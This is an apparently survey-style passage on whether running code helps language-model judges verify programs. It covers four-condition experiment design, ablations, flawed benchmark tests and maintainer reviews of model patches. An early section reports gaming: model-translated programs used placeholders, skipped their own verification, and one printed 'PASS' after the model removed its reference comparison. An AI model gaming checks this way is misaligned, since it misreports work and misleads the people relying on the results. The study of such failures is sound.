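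The benefit of selection depended strongly on the generator. On VerilogEval-v2, OpenCoder, a weaker model, rose from 31.4% to 50.0%, while GPT-5 fell from 85.9% with a single program to 84.0% after selection. GPT-5 generated the single program by taking the most likely token at each step, but the ten candidates came from more random sampling, so they may have been slightly worse to begin with. Evaluations of a selector should therefore include the model's usual single answer as a baseline, as well as a random candidate.

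### Checking programs that have already passed

A model can also review programs after an execution check has accepted them. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) tried this on programs that models had translated between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three systems for running scientific calculations in parallel. The execution check accepted 70.1% of 999 translations. DeepSeek V4 Flash then reviewed the same translations, rejecting 117 that had passed and accepting none that had failed, which lowered the pass rate to 58.4%.

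The rejected programs show that code can run successfully without being correct. Of these programs, 31 contained a placeholder instead of the real calculation, including one that filled its output with zeros and finished normally. Another 28 had numerical errors, and 25 had skipped their own verification. One program printed "PASS" after the model had removed the code for comparing the result with a reference.

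The drop of almost 12 points reflects the weak execution check more than the limits of running code. A translation passed if it finished without an error and didn't print a failure message. The original program could have supplied the expected numbers, but the check didn't compare the translation's output with them. Doing so, with some tolerance for rounding, would probably have caught many of the placeholders and numerical errors.

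The reviewer received each program's output as well as its code, so it could notice a column of zeros or an error of 255. The execution check did not use this evidence.

Shen and colleagues do not report having people check the 117 rejections, so some may have been false alarms. The reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave its verdicts a median confidence of 0.95 out of 1, but a model's confidence is weak evidence unless it has been compared with known answers. The model had also written a third of the translations itself, yet just over half of its rejections were of its own work. The 58.4% is still one model's estimate of the true pass rate and could be too low or too high. Running the original and translated programs on the same new inputs and comparing their outputs would be a good way to check it.

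## Designing a fair comparison of reading and running

When the verifiers described so far gained an interpreter, they usually gained something else too, such as better tests, access to the repository or more chances to think. Measuring the interpreter's own contribution requires adding these things one at a time.

### Four conditions

The simplest design uses one model, one set of candidates and one token budget. The model gives a verdict on every candidate under four conditions. The accuracies here are invented.

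| Condition | Where the test results come from | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Code only | No tests | 68 | |
| (b) Own tests, predicted | The model writes tests and works out by reasoning whether the program passes | 71 | 3 |
| (c) Own tests, run | The interpreter runs the tests from (b) | 82 | 11 |
| (d) Reference tests, run | The interpreter runs the benchmark's tests | 90 | 8 |

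Running the reference tests beats reading by 22 points, but only 11 of those points come from execution. Another 3 come from writing tests down, which makes the model consider particular inputs, and 8 come from having better tests. Comparing only reading with running the reference tests could therefore make the effect of execution look twice as large as it is.

The step from (b) to (c) measures the effect of the interpreter only if nothing else changes, so the model has to write its tests once, before any of them runs. Agents normally repair a failing test if it seems wrong, so an agent working freely in (c) would end up with better tests as well as real outputs. Test repair can be a separate condition. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, suggests comparing original and repaired tests on the same faults to see whether the repairs are worthwhile.

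The rule that turns test results into a verdict must also stay the same. If the model weighs its predictions in (b) but a script rejects every failing program in (c), some of the 11 points may come from the stricter rule. An experimenter can use the script in both conditions, or have the model give the verdict in both and change only whether the listed outputs are predicted or real. With the second option, the model can also disregard a bad test.

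Condition (b) should let the model reason as well as it can, because a poor baseline exaggerates the interpreter's benefit. *PAL* (2022) had OpenAI's code-davinci-002 write short Python programs to answer grade-school math problems. The model solved 72.0% of the problems when an interpreter ran the programs, but only 23.2% when it had to write the program and then state the result itself. It solved about 66% by reasoning in words without writing a program. The interpreter's advantage was therefore 49 points over stating the program's result and 6 points over reasoning in words. Current models trace code far better, but the choice of baseline matters just as much.

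The step from (c) to (d) changes both the inputs and the expected outputs. Adding a condition that runs the reference inputs with the model's expected outputs can separate the two effects. If that condition scored 84%, better inputs would account for 2 of the 8 points and better expected outputs for the other 6.

This last step can matter a lot. In *To Run or Not to Run*, three coding agents tried to repair bugs under four levels of permission to run code, and 81% to 100% of the failed attempts had passed the agent's own validation before failing the official tests. Most of the remaining errors were therefore ones the agent's own checks could not reveal. The figures don't measure how often those checks catch a bug, since an agent that catches one keeps working and may succeed.

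Any of the steps can also lower accuracy. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) describes how the developers of CodeSIM, an earlier system, tried adding model-written tests. They generated tests twice and kept only those that appeared both times, but performance still fell by 9.3 points.

### Why there may be no single share

Another invented case shows why it may not be possible to express the interpreter's contribution as a percentage of a verifier's skill.

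| | Reading | Running | Gain from the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| Strong model | 75 | 88 | 13 |
| Gain from the stronger model | 20 | 31 | |

Going from the weak model reading code to the strong model running it gains 33 points. Adding the interpreter alone gains 2 points, and switching to the strong model alone gains 20. The remaining 11 points appear only with both changes, perhaps because the strong model writes tests that are worth running. The interpreter's share of the gain therefore depends on the order of the changes. It is 2 points if the interpreter is added first and 13 if it is added second, with the rest due to the better model.

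The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive. With two parts there are two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{interpreter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(57-55)+(88-75)] = 7.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(75-55)+(88-57)] = 25.5$$

The two values add up to 33, so the interpreter's share is 23%. This share depends on splitting the 11 joint points equally, which is a convention rather than a finding. It also depends on the weak model used as the starting point. If that model scored 50% in both conditions, the interpreter would get 6.5 of 38 points, or 17%, even though the strong model performed the same.

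For most decisions, the table is more useful than the share. A team that already has the strong model and is deciding whether to build an environment for running code needs to know about the 13 points, while someone who wants to use the model on code that can't run needs the 75%.

*SolidCoder* shows that the effects of removing components one at a time may not sum to the gain from the whole system. Lee and Huang added five components to CodeSIM. The system looks for edge cases before planning, traces its program on a sample input, writes properties that the output must have, runs the program against them, and keeps every test that has ever failed. With GPT-4o, it solved 77.0% of 165 programming-contest problems, compared with 42.4% when GPT-4o answered directly. Lee and Huang then removed one component at a time. Accuracy fell by 23.7 points without the edge cases and by 7.9 when the model's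 own tracing replaced real execution. The other three removals lowered it by 13.0, 11.6 and 6.7 points. The five drops total 62.9 points, while the full system's gain over answering directly was 34.6.

Those losses sum to 62.9 points, but the whole system gained only 34.6 over GPT-4o alone. Lee and Huang call the contributions nearly additive, which is inconsistent with these numbers. CodeSIM, which has none of the five additions, solved 72.7% of the problems, more than any version of SolidCoder with four of them. Removing a component evidently disrupts the others. The 7.9 points are a reasonable estimate of what this system would lose without its interpreter, although they amount to only 13 problems. They don't measure what share of its skill comes from running code. Estimating that share with Shapley values would take results for all 32 combinations of the five components.

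### Other changes that come with an interpreter

Running code usually gives the model extra turns, and extra turns can help even without execution. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026), gpt-5-mini, without running any code, solved 28% of 37 hard LiveCodeBench problems when it answered directly and 49% when it first wrote a plan and refined it twice. A researcher who added planning and an interpreter together could easily credit the interpreter with all the improvement.

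The reading condition should get the same number of turns and tokens as the running condition, counting the interpreter's output, and be allowed to use them to recheck the code. *SolidCoder* used about 50% more tokens than CodeSIM on the contest problems and 97% more on HumanEval, and Lee and Huang leave a comparison at equal computation to future work. Several budgets are worth testing, because a model that only reads the code may need more tokens to do its best than one that can run it.

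Repository access often comes with execution, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewer. Separating their effects requires testing the model with neither, with repository access alone, with execution alone, and with both. For execution alone, chosen tests run inside the project, and the model receives their output but can't browse the files. The version with repository access alone should have the same search tools as the version with both, but no ability to run code. It must also exclude recorded results, such as error messages in the coding agent's log, which SWE-RM could read.

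Results for one agent may not hold for another, and an experiment with a single agent can't show whether they do. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) points out that the successors of SWE-bench vary the difficulty, the programming language and the kind of task, but never the agent's tools. Its experiment changed the tools while keeping the benchmark fixed, and Claude and Codex responded differently to the same change on SWE-bench.

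Tests or a reference solution in the prompt also help a model that only reads the code, so every condition should include them or none should. Even when the prompt omits them, a judge may remember the official fix from training and compare a candidate with it, so its "code only" accuracy may actually be accuracy with a reference solution. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 reproduced the official change to Django, including the exact new condition, from the task's identifier and part of one sentence of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled details of official fixes. Using private tasks, or tasks newer than the model's training data, reduces this risk.

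It also matters which model wrote the candidate programs. A judge may do worse on programs from its own model family, as with OpenAI's reviewer on Codex's code, either because it shares the family's blind spots or because those programs are harder to judge. Shared blind spots would make the interpreter more valuable, since it returns the real output whoever wrote the program. Testing two judges on programs from both of their models is enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose judge A scores 80% on A's programs and 85% on B's. If judge B scores 78% on A's programs and 83% on B's, A's programs are harder. If judge B instead scores 83% on A's and 78% on B's, each judge is weaker on its own model's programs.

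Problems in the environment, such as a missing library or a timeout, look like a faulty program in (c) and (d) but don't affect (a) and (b). On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organization Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety documents its hardware and resource limits because they may affect the results. Before starting, an experimenter should run a known correct program for each task in the same environment and, if it fails, remove that task from all four conditions.

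### Judges that learned from executed code

A verifier that runs no code may still owe much of its skill to training on execution results. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess new unit tests from the source and test code alone. It predicts whether the tests will compile and run, whether they will increase coverage, and whether they will catch more artificial bugs. The training labels for all three came from compiling and running tests in Java, Python and Go.

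*Aletheia*, JURIST, Dockerless and SWE-RM likewise learned from test results. They are "execution-free" in the sense that they don't run code when they judge it, which may be all that matters to a company that can't build an old project's environment. Their results are much weaker evidence about fields where nobody can run anything, because there would be no test results to learn from.

To measure this earlier contribution, a researcher could train two copies of one base model on the same programs, one with test results as labels and the other with people's verdicts. Each copy would then judge new programs with and without an interpreter. If the copy trained on test results judges much better without the interpreter, the interpreter contributed through training. The human labels would contain more mistakes, though, so part of the difference would come from the labels' quality rather than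 their source. Testing each copy on a programming language missing from its labeled examples would also show how far the learned skill extends.

Even a judge with no special training has probably been influenced by execution feedback, because developers now commonly use it as a reward when they train general models to write code. Condition (a) therefore measures how well such a model reads code, not how well it would read if it had been trained without execution feedback. The four conditions can isolate only what running code adds when the model judges it.

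### How many candidates to test

Using the same candidates in every condition makes small differences easier to detect. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) uses the same 100 cases to compare a full code-translation system with versions that each lack one part. Without feedback from the verifier, 17 cases no longer compiled and 6 others compiled for the first time, a net loss of 11 points. By McNemar's test, which uses only those 23 changed cases, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 3.5% of the time. Removing another part made 17 cases fail on one measure and 17 others succeed, so the score stayed the same. An interpreter can likewise correct some verdicts and spoil others, so both counts are worth publishing.

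*Verifiers in the Loop* estimates that 100 cases are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. In the invented example, if (b) and (c) give different results on 23% of candidates, an experiment needs about 150 candidates for an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point step between them at the usual 5% significance level. If (a) and (b) differ on 15%, detecting the 3-point step takes about 1,300. These numbers assume one candidate per task. Twenty programs for the same task provide much less evidence than one program for each of twenty tasks, because a model that misreads the task may misjudge all twenty programs.

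Some published comparisons are much too small to detect small differences. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* uses 37 problems, so each problem is worth 2.7 points, and the standard deviation over three runs reached 5.6 points. Adding one round of imagined execution to the planning changed the score by less than a point, so the true effect could be either a useful gain or a loss.

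### When the tests also supply the truth

If a benchmark's reference tests both define which code is correct and serve as condition (d), that condition scores 100% however poor the tests are. The 90% in the invented example depends on a better source of truth, such as careful review by experts.

A reader, by contrast, loses credit whenever a flawed test mislabels a candidate that the reader judged correctly. If a verifier is right on a share *r* of candidates, the labels are wrong on a share *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent, its measured accuracy is

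$$r(1-e)+(1-r)e$$

The table applies this to the four conditions, with labels from reference tests that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Condition | Accuracy against the truth | Accuracy against the reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Code only | 68 | 64.4 |
| (b) Own tests, predicted | 71 | 66.8 |
| (c) Own tests, run | 82 | 75.6 |
| (d) Reference tests, run | 90 | 100 |

The step for execution shrinks from 11 points to 8.8, while the step for better tests grows from 8 to 24.4. Execution now appears to explain a quarter of the total difference instead of half. In practice, the errors are not independent, because reference tests often miss narrow bugs that readers also overlook. A reader then gets credit for accepting a wrong program, so flawed labels can make a reader look better as well as worse.

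### What larger test suites revealed

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed how much a benchmark's tests could miss. Their project, EvalPlus, produced HumanEval Plus by adding tests to HumanEval. They had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each task, then changed them automatically to produce many more, which raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. They ran each candidate program and a reference program on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

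GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the larger suite, so about 20 of its 164 programs passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. If the larger suite is right about all of them, a perfect reader would have rejected those 20 programs. Graded against the original tests, it would have been marked wrong on each one and scored 88%, while running those flawed tests would have scored 100%.

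The larger suite also changed the rankings. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT at 73.2% on the original tests, but scored 64.6% to ChatGPT's 63.4% on the larger suite. The choice of inputs mattered more than the number of tests, since a reduced suite with about 16 tests per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as much as the full suite did.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, 11% of the total. One of these, a program to check whether a date is valid, contained the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`, which should apply only to months with 30 days. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the program rejected the 31st of every month. None of the original tests caught this. Any test that took its expected output from that program could have rejected a correct solution, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all of the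 reference programs.

The larger suites are still in use. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) relies on them to check code from models as recent as GPT-5.

### Errors in repository benchmarks

Repository benchmarks have a different problem, because their tests come from changes that programmers made for their own projects. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behavior that was not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

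One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that the diagrams show the types the programmer declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the official fix introduced and the description doesn't mention. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails before any test runs, so a judge that rightly approves the patch is counted as making a false acceptance. In another task, the original change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

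The flawed tasks amount to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass. Flawed tasks still affect experiments with strong coding models, whose failures will increasingly be on those tasks. Suppose the tests reject 100 of 500 patches, one per task, but 50 of the rejected patches are correct. A reader that judges every patch correctly would have a measured accuracy of 90% but would appear to accept half of all wrong patches.

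OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Of the flagged tasks, researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and any broken tasks the filter missed would raise that figure.

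Some of these flaws make the tests too lenient. The engineers named insufficient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the researchers and their agents did so in 4.1%. Leading models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark, so if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed some broken ones. Lenient tests could explain this, and so could models guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. In a comparison of verifiers, a judge that correctly rejects an incomplete fix is marked wrong if a lenient test passes it.

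### Asking the maintainers

A project can still reject a patch that passes sound tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of these patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know who had written each patch.

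The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the models' test pass rates, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. The models had only one attempt, without the feedback that a human contributor would normally get, so the result is weak evidence of what they could achieve after a round of review.

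The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. Only the last two concern correctness, so the 24-point gap probably overstates how often the tests accepted patches that don't work. The maintainers also relied mostly on reading. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic tests, and METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them less likely to look for functional bugs. Their verdicts are good evidence of whether a patch is acceptable, but in an experiment on correctness they would need to record functional faults separately from style.

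METR found little sign of tests that reject good patches. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one, though with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% may be higher because OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and because a flawed test affects results only when someone submits a correct patch that it rejects.

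A fair comparison of reading and running can combine tests with expert review of only some candidates. Experts should review every candidate on which the reader and the reference tests disagree, without knowing which of the two accepted it. They should also review a random sample of the candidates on which the two agree, because a bug that both missed would otherwise count as a success for both.

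## What an interpreter adds to the same judge

A few experiments come close to the four-condition design. They measure one judge's accuracy on one set of programs, first when it only reads the code and then when it can also run code. The change in accuracy ranges from a gain of 40 percentage points to a loss of 9, and one paper reports both.

### Hard contest problems and easy functions

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to judges that compare two answers. For code, their system works as follows:

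1. A model decides, for each program, whether running code would help to assess it.
2. If so, OpenAI's code interpreter, which combines a model with a Python sandbox, checks the program by running it and states a conclusion. It can write its own tests.
3. A model reads the task, both programs and both conclusions, and picks the better program.

If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge.

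The hard test used 310 competition-level problems from APPS. Judges chose between the dataset's own correct solution and a GPT-4 program that had failed. Those that only read the code picked the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The interpreter raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 31% to 71%. It raised GPT-4o's from 38% to 72% when the judge used ArenaHard, a detailed prompt that has the model write its own answer first.

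A judge that can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones should score about 50%, so something other than correctness must have pushed these judges below that. GPT-4 wrote all the incorrect programs and none of the correct ones, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favored text resembling their own. A program's output doesn't depend on who wrote it, so an interpreter helps more on these pairs than it usually would. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 40-point gain, 19 points only brought it up to chance.

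The bias was so consistent that always choosing the program the worst text-only judge rejected would have been right about 74% of the time, slightly more often than either judge with an interpreter. The 40 points are therefore a poor estimate of what an interpreter adds when one model wrote both programs.

On the easy test, judges built on GPT-4-class models chose correctly in more than 97% of the HumanEval-based pairs without the interpreter. Adding it lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the execution procedure introduced noise.

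An interpreter of the same quality could produce both results. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy from reading, *c* the share of its wrong verdicts that running code corrects, and *s* the share of its right verdicts that running code spoils. The gain is then

$$c(1-a) - s\,a$$

The table uses *c* = 62% and *s* = 11%, which fit GPT-4o's gain on the contest problems and the largest loss on HumanEval.

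| Accuracy from reading | Verdicts corrected, per 100 pairs | Verdicts spoiled, per 100 pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38 | 4 | +34 |
| 60% | 25 | 7 | +18 |
| 85% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 97% | 2 | 11 | −9 |

At 97% accuracy, the judge has almost no errors to correct, so even occasional bad tests do more harm than good. The real rates surely differ between hard and easy problems, and two results aren't enough to test a formula with two adjustable numbers. But the formula shows why a gain measured on hard pairs may turn into a loss on easy ones.

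The experiment changed the judging procedure as well as adding an interpreter. On the contest problems, the system fell back on the ordinary judge for only 0.2% of pairs, so the higher scores come almost entirely from the new three-step procedure. To see how much the procedure mattered, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code interpreter and a web search tool without the three steps. Its accuracy did not notably improve on any of the four datasets, including the contest problems. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

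This shows that access to the tools was not enough for GPT-4o. There is no control in which the judge follows the same three steps but checks each program by reasoning alone, so some of the gain could come from examining each program separately before comparing them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need much less guidance to use an interpreter well.

### Learning to use the interpreter

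CodeJudgeBench avoids the authorship problem because the same model wrote both programs in a pair. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test judges with and without an interpreter. A judge with the interpreter alternates between reasoning, writing Python and reading the output before giving its verdict. The table shows accuracy in percent. Pointwise ties earn half credit, so guessing gives 50% in every column.

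| Judge | Pairwise, reading | Pairwise, with interpreter | Pointwise, reading | Pointwise, with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5 | 66.3 | 53.3 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to use the interpreter | – | 69.3 | – | 60.8 |

Without special training, neither model benefited. Qwen3-8B lost 6 to 9 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 5 when it scored programs separately.

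Part of Gemini's loss may come from the experiment's limit on interpreter calls. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes called the interpreter too often, reached the limit and failed to finish properly. They say this caused its declines on other benchmarks, including a fall from 80.0% to 69.5% on the code section of RM-Bench, another test of judges.

The interpreter did help Gemini with other kinds of work. On IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows precise instructions, its pairwise accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.0%. One IFEval task is to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter "o" at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, without an interpreter, counted 23 in the first answer and 20 in the second, then chose the second for having more. The trained judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60. The code also showed that the second answer wasn't all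 in capitals, so the judge correctly chose the first.

In that example, the task stated what to count and how many were enough, so the interpreter could do nearly everything else. Judging a program is harder because the judge must also choose inputs and work out the correct outputs. This probably explains why an interpreter can help a judge count letters in a message but not assess code.

Xu and colleagues attribute the untrained Qwen models' poor results to weak coding ability. But only about 6% of the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge's executions had a syntax or formatting error, and none had a runtime error. Since most of its code ran, the poor results may be due more to what the code checked or how the judge used the output.

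Reinforcement learning made the interpreter much more useful. For each verdict, the judge received the reward

$$R = R_c\,(0.1 + 0.9\,g)$$

where *R<sub>c</sub>* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The value of *g* is 1 if the answer has the right format and the judge's code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict reached through broken code therefore earns only a tenth of the full reward. But the reward doesn't check the tests themselves, so a judge that runs a mistaken test and still picks the right program earns the full amount.

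The version in the table was trained by alternating between this reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the judge's own successful records. The judge's pairwise accuracy rose to 69.3%, 14.4 points above the untrained model with an interpreter and 8.5 points above the same model without one. A version first trained on Gemini's records reached 70.0%.

Measuring how much of that improvement depends on the interpreter requires a judge with the same training that can't run code. Xu and colleagues trained one on the same data with execution disabled. The judge with the interpreter did better on reasoning and instruction-following, and the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. They don't separate code from other reasoning in their discussion, so we can't tell how much of the 8.5 points came from training and how much from the interpreter.

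Other text-only judges show that reading code without running it can reach a similar level. RRM-32B, which has four times as many parameters and trained on about 16 times as many examples, scored 76.3% on the pairwise test. RM-R1-32B, also text-only and the same size, scored only 65.8%, so size alone doesn't explain RRM-32B's higher score. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode turned off, but in Jiang and colleagues' original evaluation it reasoned at length and scored 71% on pairs of solutions without running anything. The two evaluations use different prompts and possibly different pairs, but longer reasoning may help this model about as much as training with an interpreter.

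The trained judge also helped choose among candidate programs. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 programming tasks, it selected programs written by three models. A single attempt solved 32% of the tasks on average, compared with 39% for programs chosen by RRM-7B, a text-only judge of similar size, and 43% for those chosen by the trained judge. The two judges differ in their base models and training data, so the four-point lead doesn't measure the interpreter's contribution either.

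Results are also uneven for judges of work other than code. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to compare five judges that carry out their own checks, and found that the benefits varied. However, they describe the benchmarks as preference-oriented and call for tests of how reliably a judge finds the evidence it needs.

### A verdict before and after running a simulation

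Scientific simulations allow a closer comparison, because a program can run without error and still produce impossible physics. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 Python programs that simulate heat, waves or flowing fluids, and made a faulty version of each by changing a sign, adding a false term or disabling a calculation. The faulty programs still run, but their results may grow without limit or oscillate when they shouldn't.

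In one of their experiments, models noticed faults more often in a program's output than in its code. Eight open-weight models received a program, equations, a description in words, and a table of numerical results for the same physical system, and had to say whether all four agreed. They reported a disagreement 63% of the time when only the program was faulty, and 88% of the time when the program was correct but the numbers came from a version with the same faults.

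The models also reported a disagreement in 47% of cases where everything agreed, so the faulty code raised the rate by 16 points and the faulty output raised it by 41. Much of the advantage of seeing the output probably comes from results that grow without limit or turn into invalid numbers, which a model can recognize as wrong with hardly any knowledge of the correct answer. A fault that made a simulated object cool 3% too fast might be as hard to notice in the output as in the code.

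The models also wrongly named the numbers as the odd one out in 21% of cases where the program was wrong and the numbers were right. Yang and colleagues' judge of circuit designs made the opposite mistake and trusted test results even when the tests were wrong. A judge therefore needs to know when to trust execution results as well as how to get them.

In a separate experiment, Berman and colleagues had two Gemini models judge whether each program was physically valid, first by reading it and then after running code. In the second stage, the model received its earlier verdict and could take up to six actions, each changing the simulation or analyzing its results. Every program appeared in four forms: with its original comments, with no comments, with comments from a different kind of simulation, and with meaningless names replacing the original ones. Including the faulty versions, there were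 256 programs.

With an interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking turned off, gained 9.3 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with its thinking set to high, was already 93% accurate from reading alone and gained 1.9 points. It never changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, so it corrected about 5 of its 18 errors. The 256 programs are variants of only 32 originals, so those corrections could all come from one or two originals.

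This comparison is nearly clean because the same model judges the same program twice. But the second verdict also came after more reasoning, and no control group reread the code without running it, so some of the 9.3 points may come from reconsidering the code rather than running it.

Running the code could also reinforce a misunderstanding. When the comments came from a different kind of simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. A judge that relies on a comment describing the wrong equation can reject correct output. The model scored a faulty program above its valid counterpart in 12% of cases before execution and 13% afterward. With thinking on, execution reduced that share from 15% to 6%.

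### Finding a fault and fixing it

A judge can correctly reject a program without identifying what is wrong with it. Berman and colleagues examined the models' explanations for programs they had correctly rejected. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking missed every fault in 31% of its explanations and made false claims about the code in 21%. It often detected the effect of a reversed sign in the results but attributed it to another part of the program. Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one faulty line every time. A language model graded the explanations, so these figures are less certain than those for the accuracy of the verdicts.

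Execution can show that the output is wrong, but repairing the code also requires finding and correcting the faulty line. An interpreter may therefore help a judge and a model repairing code to different degrees. Prasad and colleagues' experiment showed that its value for repair also depends on good tests.

*To Run or Not to Run* varied only agents' ability to run code and found almost no effect on repairs. In the strictest condition, agents were told not to run tests or project scripts and did not have the software each project needs installed, but they could still run simple Python commands. In one comparison, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 63% of issues under these restrictions and 64% with unlimited execution. The restrictions reduced token use by 56% and time by 48%.

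Across Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, execution raised the repair rate by 1.25 percentage points, a net gain of five repairs in 400 attempts. This is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If execution changed the outcome of one attempt in ten, the margin of error would be about three points either way, so the true gain could be around four points.

The agents rarely needed to run code to find the right files. Claude Code edited the right ones more than 95% of the time, whether or not it could run code. It ran code to reproduce the bug in 55% of its successful attempts, but fewer than half of these runs produced information it could act on. The two commercial agents also made just a single edit in 54% to 66% of cases, with or without execution, so test results had few chances to change the patch.

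Running code may not lead an agent to a correct patch if its checks miss the error or if the model can't fix the failures they reveal. The commercial agents' failed patches had usually passed the agents' own checks, so the agents had no reason to continue. OpenCode, an open-source agent using the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, retried more often, and only 11% of its failed patches passed its own checks, but the further attempts did not produce a correct patch. Better tests would help when checks miss errors, but fixing the failures they reveal requires a model that is better at repairing code.

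Too much test output may even hinder an agent. OpenCode did best when it could run a test only once, and its model had a context window of only about 65,000 tokens, which long test logs can quickly fill. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in the 7,745 public agent records the researchers also analyzed.

Memorization is another possible reason for the small effect. The tasks came from SWE-bench, and Codex used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI later found could reproduce an official Django fix from a few clues. An agent that remembers a fix has little need to test it. The researchers cite OpenCode as evidence against this explanation, because its model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified and resolved 10% of issues with or without execution. But the original fixes were public on GitHub before they became part of the benchmark, and a model that solves only 10% of issues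 may be too weak to benefit from test results.

The repair agents also knew that there was something to fix. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests agents on bug reports for code that is already correct. When agents had neither the project's history nor a ready working environment, they tried to reproduce the bug much less often before editing, and the checks that had led them to leave correct code alone largely disappeared. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter, but it suggests that the ability to run code may matter more for deciding whether a bug exists than for repairing a known one.

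### How the gain changes with stronger judges

A stronger model can write better tests and interpret the results more reliably, which should make an interpreter more useful. But it also makes fewer mistakes when reading, which leaves less for the interpreter to correct. The table shows how much adding execution changes accuracy, in percentage points, for a weaker and a stronger judge on the same task. For RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same tools, first with a simple judging prompt and then with ArenaHard.

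| Task | Weaker judge | Change | Stronger judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS contest pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | +40 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | +34 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | +17.3 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | +4.6 |
| Simulations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | +9.3 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking | +1.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench, pairwise | Qwen3-8B | −5.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.2 |

In the first three rows, the weaker judge could already benefit from execution, and the stronger one gained less. The RewardMATH comparison used the same model with two prompts. Without tools, the better prompt raised accuracy from 75.4% to 87.9%. With tools, accuracy was about 93% for both prompts. As in the *PAL* experiment, a weak baseline exaggerated the interpreter's benefit.

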